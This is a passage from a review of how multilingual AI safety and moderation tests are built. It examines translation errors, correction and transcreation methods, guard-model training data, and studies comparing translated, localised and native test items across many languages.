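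For a 2025 review of safety research, Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024, and discarded 28% as off topic. English-only safety papers outnumbered those that covered other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

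Pairs of annotators in this review agreed well, with kappas of about 0.8, probably because it is easier to identify which languages a paper covers than to judge whether its cultural adaptation is partial or systematic. The search is a bigger weakness. Yong and colleagues looked for "safe" or "safety" in the abstracts, so they may have missed a good deal of moderation research in other languages, such as papers on hate speech that use neither word.

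All three reviews conclude that English dominates and that tests neglect local harms. These conclusions are not fully independent, because the two 2026 reviews discuss many of the same projects and both draw on the 2025 review.

The reviews are also unreliable guides to individual projects. Lemofouet and colleagues write that translating posts into English before classifying them always beats multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, actually found that translating won in 13 of 16 languages when the rival classifiers had learned from a different kind of text, and that it helped more in well-resourced languages. (This is still good news for translation. Enough of the abuse must have survived the move into English for an English classifier to recognise it.)

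The two 2026 reviews disagree about whether native speakers checked CultureGuard, a large multilingual dataset. Lemofouet and colleagues say native speakers did check it, while Mustafa and Wu gave it no points for community involvement. Because reviews can conflict like this, it is worth reading the paper that introduced a test before choosing it.

### How translation changes an item

A translated item can keep its English label only if the label is still true. It should also be about as hard to recognise as before, if anyone is going to compare scores between languages. Translation can go wrong in at least six ways. (The examples are mild or masked, and English again stands in for the other language.)

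**The translator refuses or softens the item.** For example, "Somebody should chase the [group] out of this town" becomes "The [group] may wish to leave this town", or the software returns an apology instead of a translation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) had both problems with ChatGPT while building *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions in Chinese and English. ChatGPT sometimes refused to translate, and sometimes turned an unsafe answer option into a safe one. A refusal leaves a visible gap, but someone has to read a softened question to notice that it now has two right answers. The team switched to a translation service from the Chinese company Baidu.

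Refusals to translate continued after the early chatbots. Bell and colleagues also encountered them, and found that training a language model specifically to translate made them rarer. But for low-resource languages, that training could make the later detection of abuse less accurate. Refusals are also unlikely to be random. The most violent or obscene items are the most likely to be refused, which makes the translated test milder than the English one.

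Some slurs have no direct equivalent in the target language. To translate "[Slur] shouldn't be allowed to drive", a translator could use the group's neutral name, but the word would lose its contempt, even though the sentence would still be discriminatory. Replacing the slur with a general insult, as in "Idiots shouldn't be allowed to drive", keeps the sentence rude but no longer attacks a protected group. If the translator keeps the English slur, readers may not know it. The best choice is a local slur of similar force, if one exists, and only someone familiar with local abuse can judge its force.

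**The insult becomes too formal.** Bengali has three words for "you". The most familiar, *tui*, suits close friends and small children but is insulting to a stranger. English has only one, so a translator must infer from context which Bengali word to use, and choosing a more formal one to be safe turns "Who asked you, grandpa?" into a polite question. The Malay speakers who worked on RabakBench noticed that correct spelling also made insults milder.

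**The target group has no local counterpart.** A joke about drivers from Florida means little in Dhaka. The translator can keep Florida, which preserves the literal meaning but loses the point, or substitute people from a nearby district, which may bring in a real local grudge much stronger or weaker than the original. Projects disagree about what to do. IndoSafety replaced Africans with Papuans in a racist prompt, whereas LinguaSafe's instructions are to keep the original nationality or ethnic group in items about regional prejudice.

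**Translation can add toxicity by mistake.** If a program picks the wrong sense of "ass" in "The old ass carried the baskets to market", a sentence about a donkey becomes vulgar. The translation is still labeled harmless, so if a system flags the vulgar word, the test counts it as a false positive.

A test item's label can become wrong even when the translation is accurate. "You old owl!" is affectionate in English, but in Hindi, calling someone an owl means calling them a fool. A check that compares meanings word by word would not find this problem.

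*Aya Model* (2024), which introduced a multilingual language model, offers a larger but less certain example. Its developers translated English prompts chosen for being non-toxic, then used software to score the translations for toxicity. The share scored as toxic was about five percentage points higher in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages. Either translation had made some prompts offensive or the software was stricter in those four languages, and only native speakers could tell which.

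These errors lower the score of even a perfect system. Suppose a test has 100 hateful and 100 harmless items. Translation makes ten of the hateful ones harmless and five of the harmless ones hateful, and nobody corrects the labels. A system that judges every translated item correctly flags 90 items labelled hateful and five labelled harmless. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 90 out of 95, and

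F1 = 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 10 + 5) ≈ 0.92

If the Tamil translations contain twice as many of these errors as the Malay ones, a perfect system will appear worse at Tamil than at Malay.

### Word lists as an early check

Meta's translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) set out to measure one of these errors, added toxicity, which it defined as toxic words in a translation that have no basis in the original. Its researchers collected lists of toxic words in 200 languages so that a program could search a translation for listed words and check whether the original contained any.

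A list takes few resources and anyone can inspect it, but it misses a lot. Many languages add endings to words for case, number or tense, so a list with only the basic form of an insult misses its other forms. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), a follow-up covering 164 of the languages, asked people to look for such misses in sentences where the program had found nothing. They could mark a word only if it was a toxic variant of one on the list, even if they personally considered other words toxic, so the check could not find slurs that were missing from the list entirely.

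Word lists also ignore context. A list with "banana" on it flags every fruit seller, and a list without it misses the insult.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, tried the lists on toxic prompts in 28 languages. On average, about 24% of the prompts contained a listed word, with a low of 10% in Japanese and a high of 46% in Thai. This isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because half of the English prompts behind the set were not openly toxic and had been selected because they led to toxic continuations. The lists flagged almost none of the harmless text. They are useful for spotting an obscenity that a translator has added, but they say little about whether an insult has survived.

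### LinguaSafe's repair procedure

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, took a more ambitious approach. Their test has 45,000 items in 12 languages, including Bengali and Malay, and much of it began as English. They corrected the translations in four steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model produces a first version.
2. A language model lists the errors in it and grades each as critical, major or minor. It then gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the item still does its job as a safety test. If accuracy and the job conflict, the job comes first.
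3. If the score is too low, a language model rewrites the item using the list of errors.
4. Native or near-native speakers review the result, revise it where necessary, and record how confident they are. A second person checks at least 10% of the items, and safety experts and cultural consultants help to review a random 5% and those with low confidence.

The instructions address several of the errors described above by telling the model to adapt names, currencies and addresses, replace idioms with local ones, and never soften the harm. If the model still refuses to translate, it may return a fixed refusal sentence, which makes the missing translation easy to find.

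In a random sample of 500 items, plain machine translation had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After the full procedure, the rates were 12% and 3%. This large drop is strong evidence that correction works. Tests built without correction may therefore contain many translation errors, though Ning and colleagues don't say how many of the errors they found were serious enough to change a label.

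The remaining translation errors still matter for comparisons between languages. GPT-4o's vulnerability score (higher is worse) was 24.5 in Bengali and 19.9 in Malay. This 4.6-point gap is smaller than the nine-point difference in translation error rates, so translation errors could account for some of it.

The rule against softening may also cause bias, because it allows a translation to be more harmful than the original but never less. If reviewers often choose the harsher wording when in doubt, the translated items will be more extreme than the English ones and may be easier for a moderation system to catch.

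### Paying people to recreate the items

de Wynter and colleagues relied on professional translators from the start. They took 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of nearly 100,000 toxic sentences from Reddit, and hired native speakers to transcreate them. The translators saw how each sentence continued, so that they could tell what its writer had meant. They could use any dialect they knew, and the instructions encouraged them to replace American references with the closest local equivalent. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution.

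Nobody counted the replacements, but the translators observed that many American references, such as Donald Trump, did not need replacing because people everywhere know them. A foreign name does not always make an item unsuitable. People in Dhaka also argue about American politics, so a realistic Bengali test should include some of it.

According to Mustafa and Wu, the translators earned between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour. If one person can transcreate 20 short prompts an hour (a guess), 1,000 prompts take 50 hours and cost between $950 and $2,700 per language, not counting labelling, checking and management. Many research grants can cover these wages, and finding qualified people for a small language may be the harder problem.

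The transcreated prompts were good enough for annotators to reach an average weighted kappa of 0.62. But de Wynter and colleagues did not machine-translate the same prompts for comparison, so the benefit of professional transcreation over a procedure like LinguaSafe's is unknown.

### What correction cannot supply

Even a perfectly translated test based on RealToxicityPrompts, with some of the names changed, would cover only what Reddit users write about. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on subjects such as good manners during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. These items test moral judgement, not moderation, but adapting an English set would be unlikely to produce anything like them.

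de Wynter and colleagues recognised this and added 50 to 100 hand-written prompts per language. (Ning and colleagues overlook them when they write that RTP-LX has no native data.) Each prompt had to avoid open profanity, be hard to translate into English, and relate to the local culture. For Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, the team also drew on existing datasets, because such prompts were difficult to find.

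The rules for choosing prompts are better suited to testing chatbots than to testing platform moderation. A prompt qualified if it could lead to an answer that offends a native speaker. One Thai example asks only what a monarch's role in a country is. A chatbot should answer that carefully, but a moderator should not delete the question. Anyone reusing these prompts to test moderation would have to relabel them.

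LinguaSafe also has native material, from forums and social media and from searches by native speakers and language experts. However, its builders used two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, to pick out the harmful texts. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, tested both models on toxic Thai tweets. Llama Guard 3 caught 11.5% of them and MD-Judge less than 1%. If the filter worked as poorly on LinguaSafe's Thai posts, it would have removed most of the local abuse the builders had collected. The abuse it kept would be the kind that guard models already detect, so the test would make them look more accurate than they are.

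Requiring identical items in every language can also remove local material. For SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a scheme with eight categories of harm and dropped one, sensitive topics, because answers to political questions might differ between Chinese and English. (Mustafa and Wu write that the answers did differ systematically, which goes further than the stated reason.) Zhang and colleagues also removed individual questions that might have different answers in the two cultures. This made the two versions easier to compare but removed the questions that could show a cultural difference.

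Their final check was also biased in GPT-4's favour. They rechecked only the questions that GPT-4 had answered differently from the human annotators, after a sample suggested that 97% of the others were correct. This saved a lot of work, but it meant that faulty questions stayed in if GPT-4 had given the same faulty answer, while those that had lowered its score were corrected or removed. GPT-4 ranked first, and its lead was probably too large for this bias to explain, but its score may be a little too high.

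### Translating by the million

Careful correction is slow, and training a guard model takes far more text than testing one. Kumar and colleagues assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest are real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers labelled the English text with the help of language models and copied the labels to the translations.

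This approach covers many languages quickly, reuses the English labels, and allows comparisons between languages because the items match. It also produced a good guard model, PolyGuard, whose best version had an average F1 of 75 on outside multilingual tests, compared with 71 for the strongest rival.

To check the translations, three people per language rated 50 examples, giving an average quality score of 81 out of 100. Labels for the English and translated versions agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The annotators agreed with each other much less (0.46), so for these items the labels depended more on who judged the text than on whether it was translated. But the same people judged both versions, and they were likely to give the second version the same label as the first. Fifty examples are also too few to reveal a rare problem, and none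 of the 17 languages is as short of data as Tigrinya or Sundanese.

Kumar and colleagues also built a test of 29,000 items by translating English examples with a more careful method. Their own model, PolyGuard, led its nearest rival by 19 points on this test but by only four on outside tests. PolyGuard was trained on text from the same source as the new test, so the test exaggerates its advantage. A comparison of training data shows how misleading such an overlap could be. The table gives results for two versions of PolyGuard, built on the open models Qwen2.5 and Ministral.

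| Training data | Translated test, F1 (Qwen2.5 / Ministral) | Outside tests, recall (Qwen2.5 / Ministral) |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85 / 84 | 80 / 77 |
| Real conversations only | 65 / 63 | 82 / 86 |
| Both | 84 / 83 | 81 / 77 |

The two larger versions of the model scored very poorly on the translated test when trained on real conversations. On the outside tests, which include real posts, they did better with real conversations than with translations, even though there were less than a third as many conversations. The outside figures measure only recall, so a model that flags more of everything would score higher, and the third, much smaller version did better with translations on both kinds of test. Still, a developer who had only the translated test would have had no reason to suspect that real conversations were worth collecting.

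*CultureGuard* (2025) tries to adapt safety data to local cultures at scale. A language model first adapts the English examples, for instance by replacing Social Security numbers with Aadhaar numbers, and software then translates them. The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages. Mustafa and Wu credit its guard model with a 31% improvement over English-only ones. This is a worthwhile gain for speakers who would otherwise have had a model trained on English, but it doesn't show that the model recognises local harms, because the dataset has only the risk categories of the English original. *CREST* (2025), which presents another guard model trained on translations, also acknowledges that subtle cultural cues may be lost.

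Errors do less harm in a training set than in a test set. When Kumar and colleagues removed the poorest translations from their training data, the results did not consistently improve, presumably because a model learns from the general pattern and a few bad examples have little effect. In a test, every wrong label counts against a system that gets the item right. A developer with a limited budget could therefore reasonably train on machine translations and pay native speakers to build and check the test.

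## Experiments that compare translated, reworded and localised items

Paying native speakers to build a test is worthwhile only if their items lead to different conclusions from translated ones. Several research teams have investigated this by comparing versions of the same item. A developer can't find it out by running a system on one translated test and one native test, because the two will probably also differ in subject, length and severity. Comparing the translated and native parts of a mixed set such as LinguaSafe has the same problem.

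### An experiment that could separate the causes

Suppose a system misses a Bengali post claiming that a religious minority spreads disease. The system may be poor at Bengali, the wording may have caused the error, or the system may not recognise a local reference. A tester could separate these explanations by preparing six versions of the item.

| Version | Compare it with | Effect it shows |
|---|---|---|
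| 1. English original | – | – |
| 2. English, reworded | Version 1 | Wording |
| 3. Bengali, literal translation | Version 1 | Language, plus any translation errors |
| 4. Bengali, literal translation reworded | Version 3 | Wording in Bengali |
| 5. Bengali, localised | Version 3 | Local references and wording together |
| 6. Localised version put into English | Version 5 | Language, when the content is local |

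The reworded versions are controls for wording. Suppose a system catches 80% of the literal Bengali items, 73% after a native speaker has rephrased them without adding anything local, and 70% of the localised ones. Wording then accounts for seven of the ten points lost between the literal and localised items. Without the reworded versions, a tester could blame the whole fall on ignorance of local references. This is a realistic worry, since some models in the IndoSafety tests behaved quite differently in formal and colloquial Indonesian.

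The harm is difficult to hold constant when a localiser changes the target group, so local judges should rate the severity of both versions without knowing which is which. The tester can then drop the pairs whose ratings differ.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would cover only harms that exist in both places, so it couldn't show which harms a translated test leaves out. To study native authorship, the tester could give Bengali writers the same brief, such as "claim that a minority spreads disease", without showing them the English item. Half of the writers could also get advice from a sociologist, to test the value of consultation.

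### Literal and localised questions in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues compared versions 1, 3 and 5. They built their dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a chatbot should refuse. They translated the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results to make the literal versions. Native speakers on the research team then rewrote these as localised versions and checked each other's work.

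The published examples suggest that localising sometimes changed very little. In one Swahili pair, about opening a fake bank account, the only difference is that the literal version uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localised version uses the colloquial *feki*. An Amharic pair changes a polite "you" to a familiar one. Both changes affect register and add no local reference. In a Hausa pair, the harm itself changes, because the English question is about American Indians but the localised Hausa version is about people from India who were born in America. These few examples may not be typical, but they show why someone should check that the two versions still match.

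Oppong and colleagues took measurements inside three open models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a prompt, and this list can be treated as a position in space. The researchers averaged the positions of harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. They call the resulting arrow from safe to harmful the English refusal direction because earlier research had linked such arrows to refusals.

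They then drew the same kind of arrow for each African language and calculated how far it goes in the English direction. If r is the English arrow and d is the other language's arrow,

retained share = (d · r) / (r · r) × 100

Suppose the English arrow goes four steps east, and the Swahili arrow goes one step east and three north. The retained share is (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) / (4 × 4) = 25%. The steps north don't affect the share, and a Swahili arrow that went west would have a negative share. The table gives the shares at layer 16 for the literal and localised versions.

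| Retained share, literal / localised | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations retain less than 10% in both versions. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where localising the questions also made almost no difference. The literal version retains slightly more in ten of the twelve combinations, but the largest gap is 3.2 points, and which version retains more can change from one layer to another. In this experiment, changing the language therefore had a much larger effect than changing the wording.

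The size of the language effect is less certain than it looks. English retains 100% by definition, because the English prompts define the arrow. The safe prompts came from a prompt-safety collection for English, a set of translated sentences for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the other three languages, so part of the gap between English and Twi could reflect the kind of safe text used for each.

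The comparison between literal and localised versions avoids that problem. Both start from the same safe prompts, so subtracting one retained share from the other cancels those prompts out. Without reworded controls, Oppong and colleagues couldn't have attributed a large gap to local references. But a small gap means that wording and local references together had little average effect, unless their effects offset each other. These are averages over many questions, so localisation could still matter a great deal for some.

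### Similar arrows and rare refusals

Oppong and colleagues also report that the literal and localised arrows point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. They take this as a sign that the models represent the two versions as similar in meaning. However, some of the similarity arises because both arrows start from the same point.

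Suppose the literal questions are on average ten steps east and one step north of the safe prompts, and the localised ones are ten steps east and one step south. The cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99 / 101 ≈ 0.98

If the refusal direction runs north, the literal questions move towards refusal and the localised ones move away from it, despite the similarity of 0.98. The Hausa results for Qwen2.5 follow this pattern, with a similarity of 0.95 between the two arrows but a positive retained share for one and a negative share for the other. High similarity is therefore poor evidence that localisation makes no difference to safety, and the retained shares are better evidence.

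Internal signals predicted refusals badly, which makes them a convenient but poor substitute for reading replies in Twi. The researchers calculated how likely the models were to begin a reply with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *samahani*. Hausa had some of the weakest internal signals but by far the highest refusal probability, at 3.6% for literal questions and 4.0% for localised ones. Swahili's refusal probability, averaged across models, was about 0.2%. Even if Llama accounted for all of that, its own probability would be no more than about 1%, despite its retained share of 27%.

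The refusal measure also has faults. Llama answered both versions of the bank account question by saying in Swahili that it could not open accounts. A list of stock phrases can easily miss such a reply because it doesn't begin with *samahani*. Some models also barely understood the questions. Qwen2.5 replied in French to a Twi prompt and guessed that the language was Wolof, and Mistral produced strings of non-words in Amharic. A model that can't understand a question won't refuse it, so the lack of a refusal tells us little about its safety training. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that larger models may behave differently. Their results concern chatbots' refusals, so a moderation system that classifies posts in these languages would need its own test.

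### The same item before and after translation

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) has the best controls of any study here. (This is not the Kumar who led the work on PolyGuard.) The experiment, published in October, covers stereotypes rather than moderation. Each item has a short context and two continuations, one stereotyped and one not. For example, after a sentence about a nurse finishing a night shift, one continuation begins "She was exhausted" and the other "He was exhausted". The score compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two continuations. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and higher scores mean a preference for the stereotype.

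Kumar used Google Translate to translate 362 English items into French, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, producing 2,534 items. He removed 37 in which the two continuations had become identical, often because the language doesn't distinguish "he" from "she". He used ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters to score the rest. As a control, he reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English.

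The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in all seven other languages. It fell by 0.030 in Hindi and 0.029 in Swahili, whereas rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by about 0.008. In Spanish it fell by only 0.007, so without the reworded English items for comparison, someone could have mistaken an effect of wording for a small difference between languages.

Kumar then checked whether the items that scored high in English also scored high after translation.

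| Change to the item | Correlation between scores before and after |
|---|---|
| English reworded in English | 0.48 |
| English translated | 0.23 |
| English translated, fully faithful translations only | 0.27 |
| Hindi translation reworded in Hindi | 0.84 |
| Spanish translation reworded in Spanish | 0.82 |

Translation errors don't explain the weak correlation, which rose only from 0.23 to 0.27 when Kumar kept just the 69% of translations that a language model rated fully faithful. However, the model may have missed subtle shifts in meaning that a native speaker would notice. Random noise in the Hindi scores doesn't explain the weak correlation either, since those scores barely changed when a model reworded the Hindi.

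The Hindi and Spanish rewordings were gentler than the English ones, which makes 0.84 and 0.48 hard to compare. Only about a third of the attempted rewordings passed the checks, and they left 41% of the text fields unchanged. But the English scores are clearly unreliable, and that alone would weaken their link with any translation. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

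0.23 / √(0.48 × 0.84) ≈ 0.36

This is a rough estimate, because the 0.84 applies to a selected group of Hindi items and the 0.23 to all seven languages. Even so, most of the variation between items in another language seems to have little to do with how they scored in English.

If moderation items behave in the same way, a system can get the same overall score on a translated test in two languages while failing different items. Suppose it fails 20 of 100 items in English and 20 in Hindi. If the failures in the two languages are independent, only about four items (20% of 20) will fail in both. A developer might infer from the matching scores that the system has the same weaknesses in both languages, but fixing the 20 English failures would deal with only about four of the Hindi ones.

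Even when the link is weak, Hindi items that resemble real Hindi posts and have the right labels still measure how the system handles such posts. But the tester can't assume that an item will be hard, revealing or typical in Hindi because it was in English. Testers can use item bias statistics to check individual items for the same problem.

Kumar can't tell whether the models' stereotypes differ in Hindi or the translated items no longer express the original stereotypes. The experiment had no localised items, so it doesn't show whether local references would have changed the scores further.

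He does show how easily an experiment like this can miss a real difference. He added artificial shifts to the scores and reran the analysis. With about 360 items, the analysis detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. He estimates that finding the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items per language. When he deliberately reintroduced two labelling errors, including reading a dataset's stereotype labels backwards, every real difference disappeared from the results. A study that reports the same results for translated and localised items should therefore show that its analysis could have detected a difference.

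### Local subjects, written first in English

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) kept the local content the same and changed the language, which corresponds to versions 5 and 6 of the ideal experiment. Researchers with regional, sociolinguistic and political expertise wrote 500 prompts in English about matters such as caste, religious hatred and health rumours in South Asia. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Bengali, Odia and Urdu, giving 6,000 prompts in total. IndicSafe is therefore one of the few tests with local content that was not originally written in the target languages.

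Ten chatbots answered the prompts, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. They describe this as different judgments in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. This overstates the inconsistency, because one different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it about 0.84¹² ≈ 12% of the time.

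The paper also gives a consistency rate for each chatbot, from 58% for Mistral to 85% for Grok-3. These must come from a looser measure, because they can't average 12.8%. These rates are probably a better guide to how often a user would notice a difference.

GPT-4o's labelling mistakes would also reduce agreement. In a sample of 400 answers, it labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If the chatbots had behaved identically in every language and GPT-4o had made errors independently at that rate, all 12 labels would have been correct only 0.88¹² ≈ 22% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri didn't reword prompts within a language, so their results don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the language. Some of it probably does, since Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more ambiguous answers and refusals than Hindi and Marathi.

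*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used a check that is useful for any study with a model as judge. It translated every chatbot reply back into English and repeated the judging in English. The main result held, so it didn't depend on the judge's skill in the other languages. The check can mislead, though, because a translator may turn a garbled reply into a clear one.

Writing the prompts in English first probably removed some of the most local material from IndicSafe. Translators were instructed to use a formal or neutral register unless the context demanded otherwise, and to replace or drop untranslatable prompts. The prompts cover local subjects, but they are less likely to contain the insults and spellings people use when arguing about those subjects in Odia.

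In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated 280 general English prompts into five Indian languages, and student reviewers corrected the translations. Averaged over three models, the share of harmful answers was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati. The difference between Hindi and Gujarati is a good reason to test Indian languages separately. But the experiment included no localised or reworded versions, so it can't show whether Gujarati prompts about local matters would have produced a higher or lower share of harmful answers.

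Other projects have localised their items without a comparison to show what that achieved. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), native speakers adapted English prompts into languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Singaporean Malay. The team avoided machine translation because it can flatten the register and introduce serious errors. Comparing the human versions with machine translations of the same prompts would show how much this sensible precaution matters.

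### Original posts and their translations

Two earlier studies started from text that people had written. One of them, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), collected 425,000 passages in 17 languages, mostly from the web, and had language models continue them. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, produced more toxic text after these passages than after the transcreated prompts in RTP-LX.

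Jain and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference, which appears to favour native text. The natural passages averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the sentences behind RTP-LX. The two sets also have different subjects. A fair comparison would cut the passages to the same length and match them for toxicity.

The natural set also contains many translations. For nine of the languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Korean, pages with listed bad words had already been filtered out of the web collection, and fewer than one passage in 10,000 was toxic. The team therefore added about 70,000 machine-translated passages. The toxicity scores of originals and translations had a correlation of 0.725, compared with 0.23 for Kumar's stereotype items. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because open abuse is easier to translate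 than a faint preference between two sentences. The scores came from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and the set includes only languages it supports. None of them is as short of data as Twi or Tigrinya, so the correlation could well be lower where translation is poorer.

In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) ran a cleaner comparison, changing only the text of each post and keeping its original label. They asked GPT-3.5 to identify hatred of LGBTQIA+ people in posts written in Italian, Chinese and a mixture of English and Tamil. The same model then translated the posts into English and classified them again.

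| F1 score | Original post | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| English-Tamil | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Translation lowered the score by four to six points in each case. The errors that native speakers found explain part of the loss. A southern Italian slur for gay men became "rich man" because the slur resembles the Italian word for rich. A Tamil speaker used the number 9, a coded term for transgender people, and the translation turned it into a mark of 9 out of 10.

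Chan and colleagues also report that agreement with the correct Chinese labels, measured by kappa, fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The 0.25 figure is almost certainly a mistake. It matches the kappa for translated English-Tamil to four decimal places, and the precision and recall reported for Chinese imply a kappa of about 0.50. The loss in Chinese was therefore probably similar to the loss in Italian.

These translations are into English, whereas a test builder usually translates out of it. The study is still relevant because it shows that translation can remove signals in native speakers' posts. However, newer translation systems may handle the slang that GPT-3.5 missed, and Bell and colleagues found cases in which translating posts first helped.

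*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used example texts to steer a language model away from toxic output. Translated examples reduced the model's toxicity by 38%, compared with 33% for examples originally written in the target language. But the 600 test prompts were themselves translated from English, which may have favoured the translated examples. The result also concerns training data, so it doesn't show that translated items make a good test.

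### Which tests agree with human judgement?

If native items are better, scores on them should agree more closely with people's judgements of the systems. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared test scores with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. In Chinese, the correlation with the votes was 0.68 for CMMLU, a locally made knowledge test, but 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU, a widely used English knowledge test.

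This is evidence for local tests, but strong models tend to do well on every test and also please users. A test could therefore match the votes mainly because it measures general ability well.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models translated versions of MMLU and seven native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They then asked whether a model's score on the translated MMLU helped to predict its score on the native tests, after controlling for the model's size and its reading skill in the language.

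The translated score clearly helped explain results on four native tests and marginally on two. It helped most on a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, where it explained a further 13% of the variation between models. It did not reliably add anything for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. Agreement in rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.89 to 0.51 and was lowest for SwedishFacts. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that two tests put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about 76%.

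SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be partly responsible. But the pattern fits the argument that translated tests are least reliable on local material.

*MultiLoKo* (2025) found that a model's scores on locally written and translated questions differed by up to 22 points for some languages, but the order of the 11 models stayed the same. If moderation tests behave similarly, a company could use a translated test to choose between systems but not to estimate how much hate speech the chosen system would catch. Rankings are easier to preserve when the models differ widely in ability, so a translated test would be less reliable for choosing between two similar systems.

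Exam questions written in a language such as Estonian don't necessarily test a model's command of that language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that progress on common multilingual tests, including INCLUDE, which uses exam questions from the countries concerned, largely reflects progress in English reasoning and knowledge. Results from a simple test of translating text into another language and back agreed much better with users' votes, with a correlation of 0.94.

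All of this work on human judgement concerns general ability, so it doesn't establish the criterion validity of any moderation test.

### What the comparisons say about native items

The studies don't all compare the same things, so they can't simply be counted for and against native items.

| Study | Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Original posts and their English translations | Favours original posts |
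| *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* | Local and translated knowledge tests | Favours local tests, without a control for general ability |
| Thellmann and colleagues | Native and translated knowledge tests | Favours native tests for local facts, less so for shared subjects |
| *MultiLoKo* | Local and translated questions | Large difference in some scores, none in rankings |
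| Oppong and colleagues | Literal and localised questions | Little average difference |
| Jain and colleagues | Web passages and transcreated prompts | Cannot tell, because length and subject differ |
| Kumar | Original, reworded and translated items | Cannot tell, because there are no local items |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Local prompts in 12 languages | Cannot tell, because every prompt is local and translated |
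| Shukla and colleagues | General prompts in six languages | Cannot tell, because no prompt is local |

LoDNA's finding of little difference is compatible with the results that favour local material. Oppong and colleagues adapted harms already in an English list, sometimes by changing a single word, whereas the Swedish and Chinese tests contain knowledge that the English test never covered. Localising an imported item may therefore add little, while adding subjects missing from the imported list could add much more. This would be a reason to have experts work on the harm taxonomy before the wording.

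None of these experiments separates the effect of native authorship from that of local content, or compares versions built with and without a specialist's advice. IndicSafe's writers had relevant expertise, but there are no prompts by non-experts to compare with theirs.

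## Evidence from moderation systems in use

Platforms rarely publish enough for outsiders to check whether a moderation test's scores predict how well systems perform in use. Some researchers have therefore drawn random samples of real posts, paid people to label them, and run the moderation systems on those posts. Others have interviewed users and moderators or counted published moderation decisions.

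### Random samples of tweets

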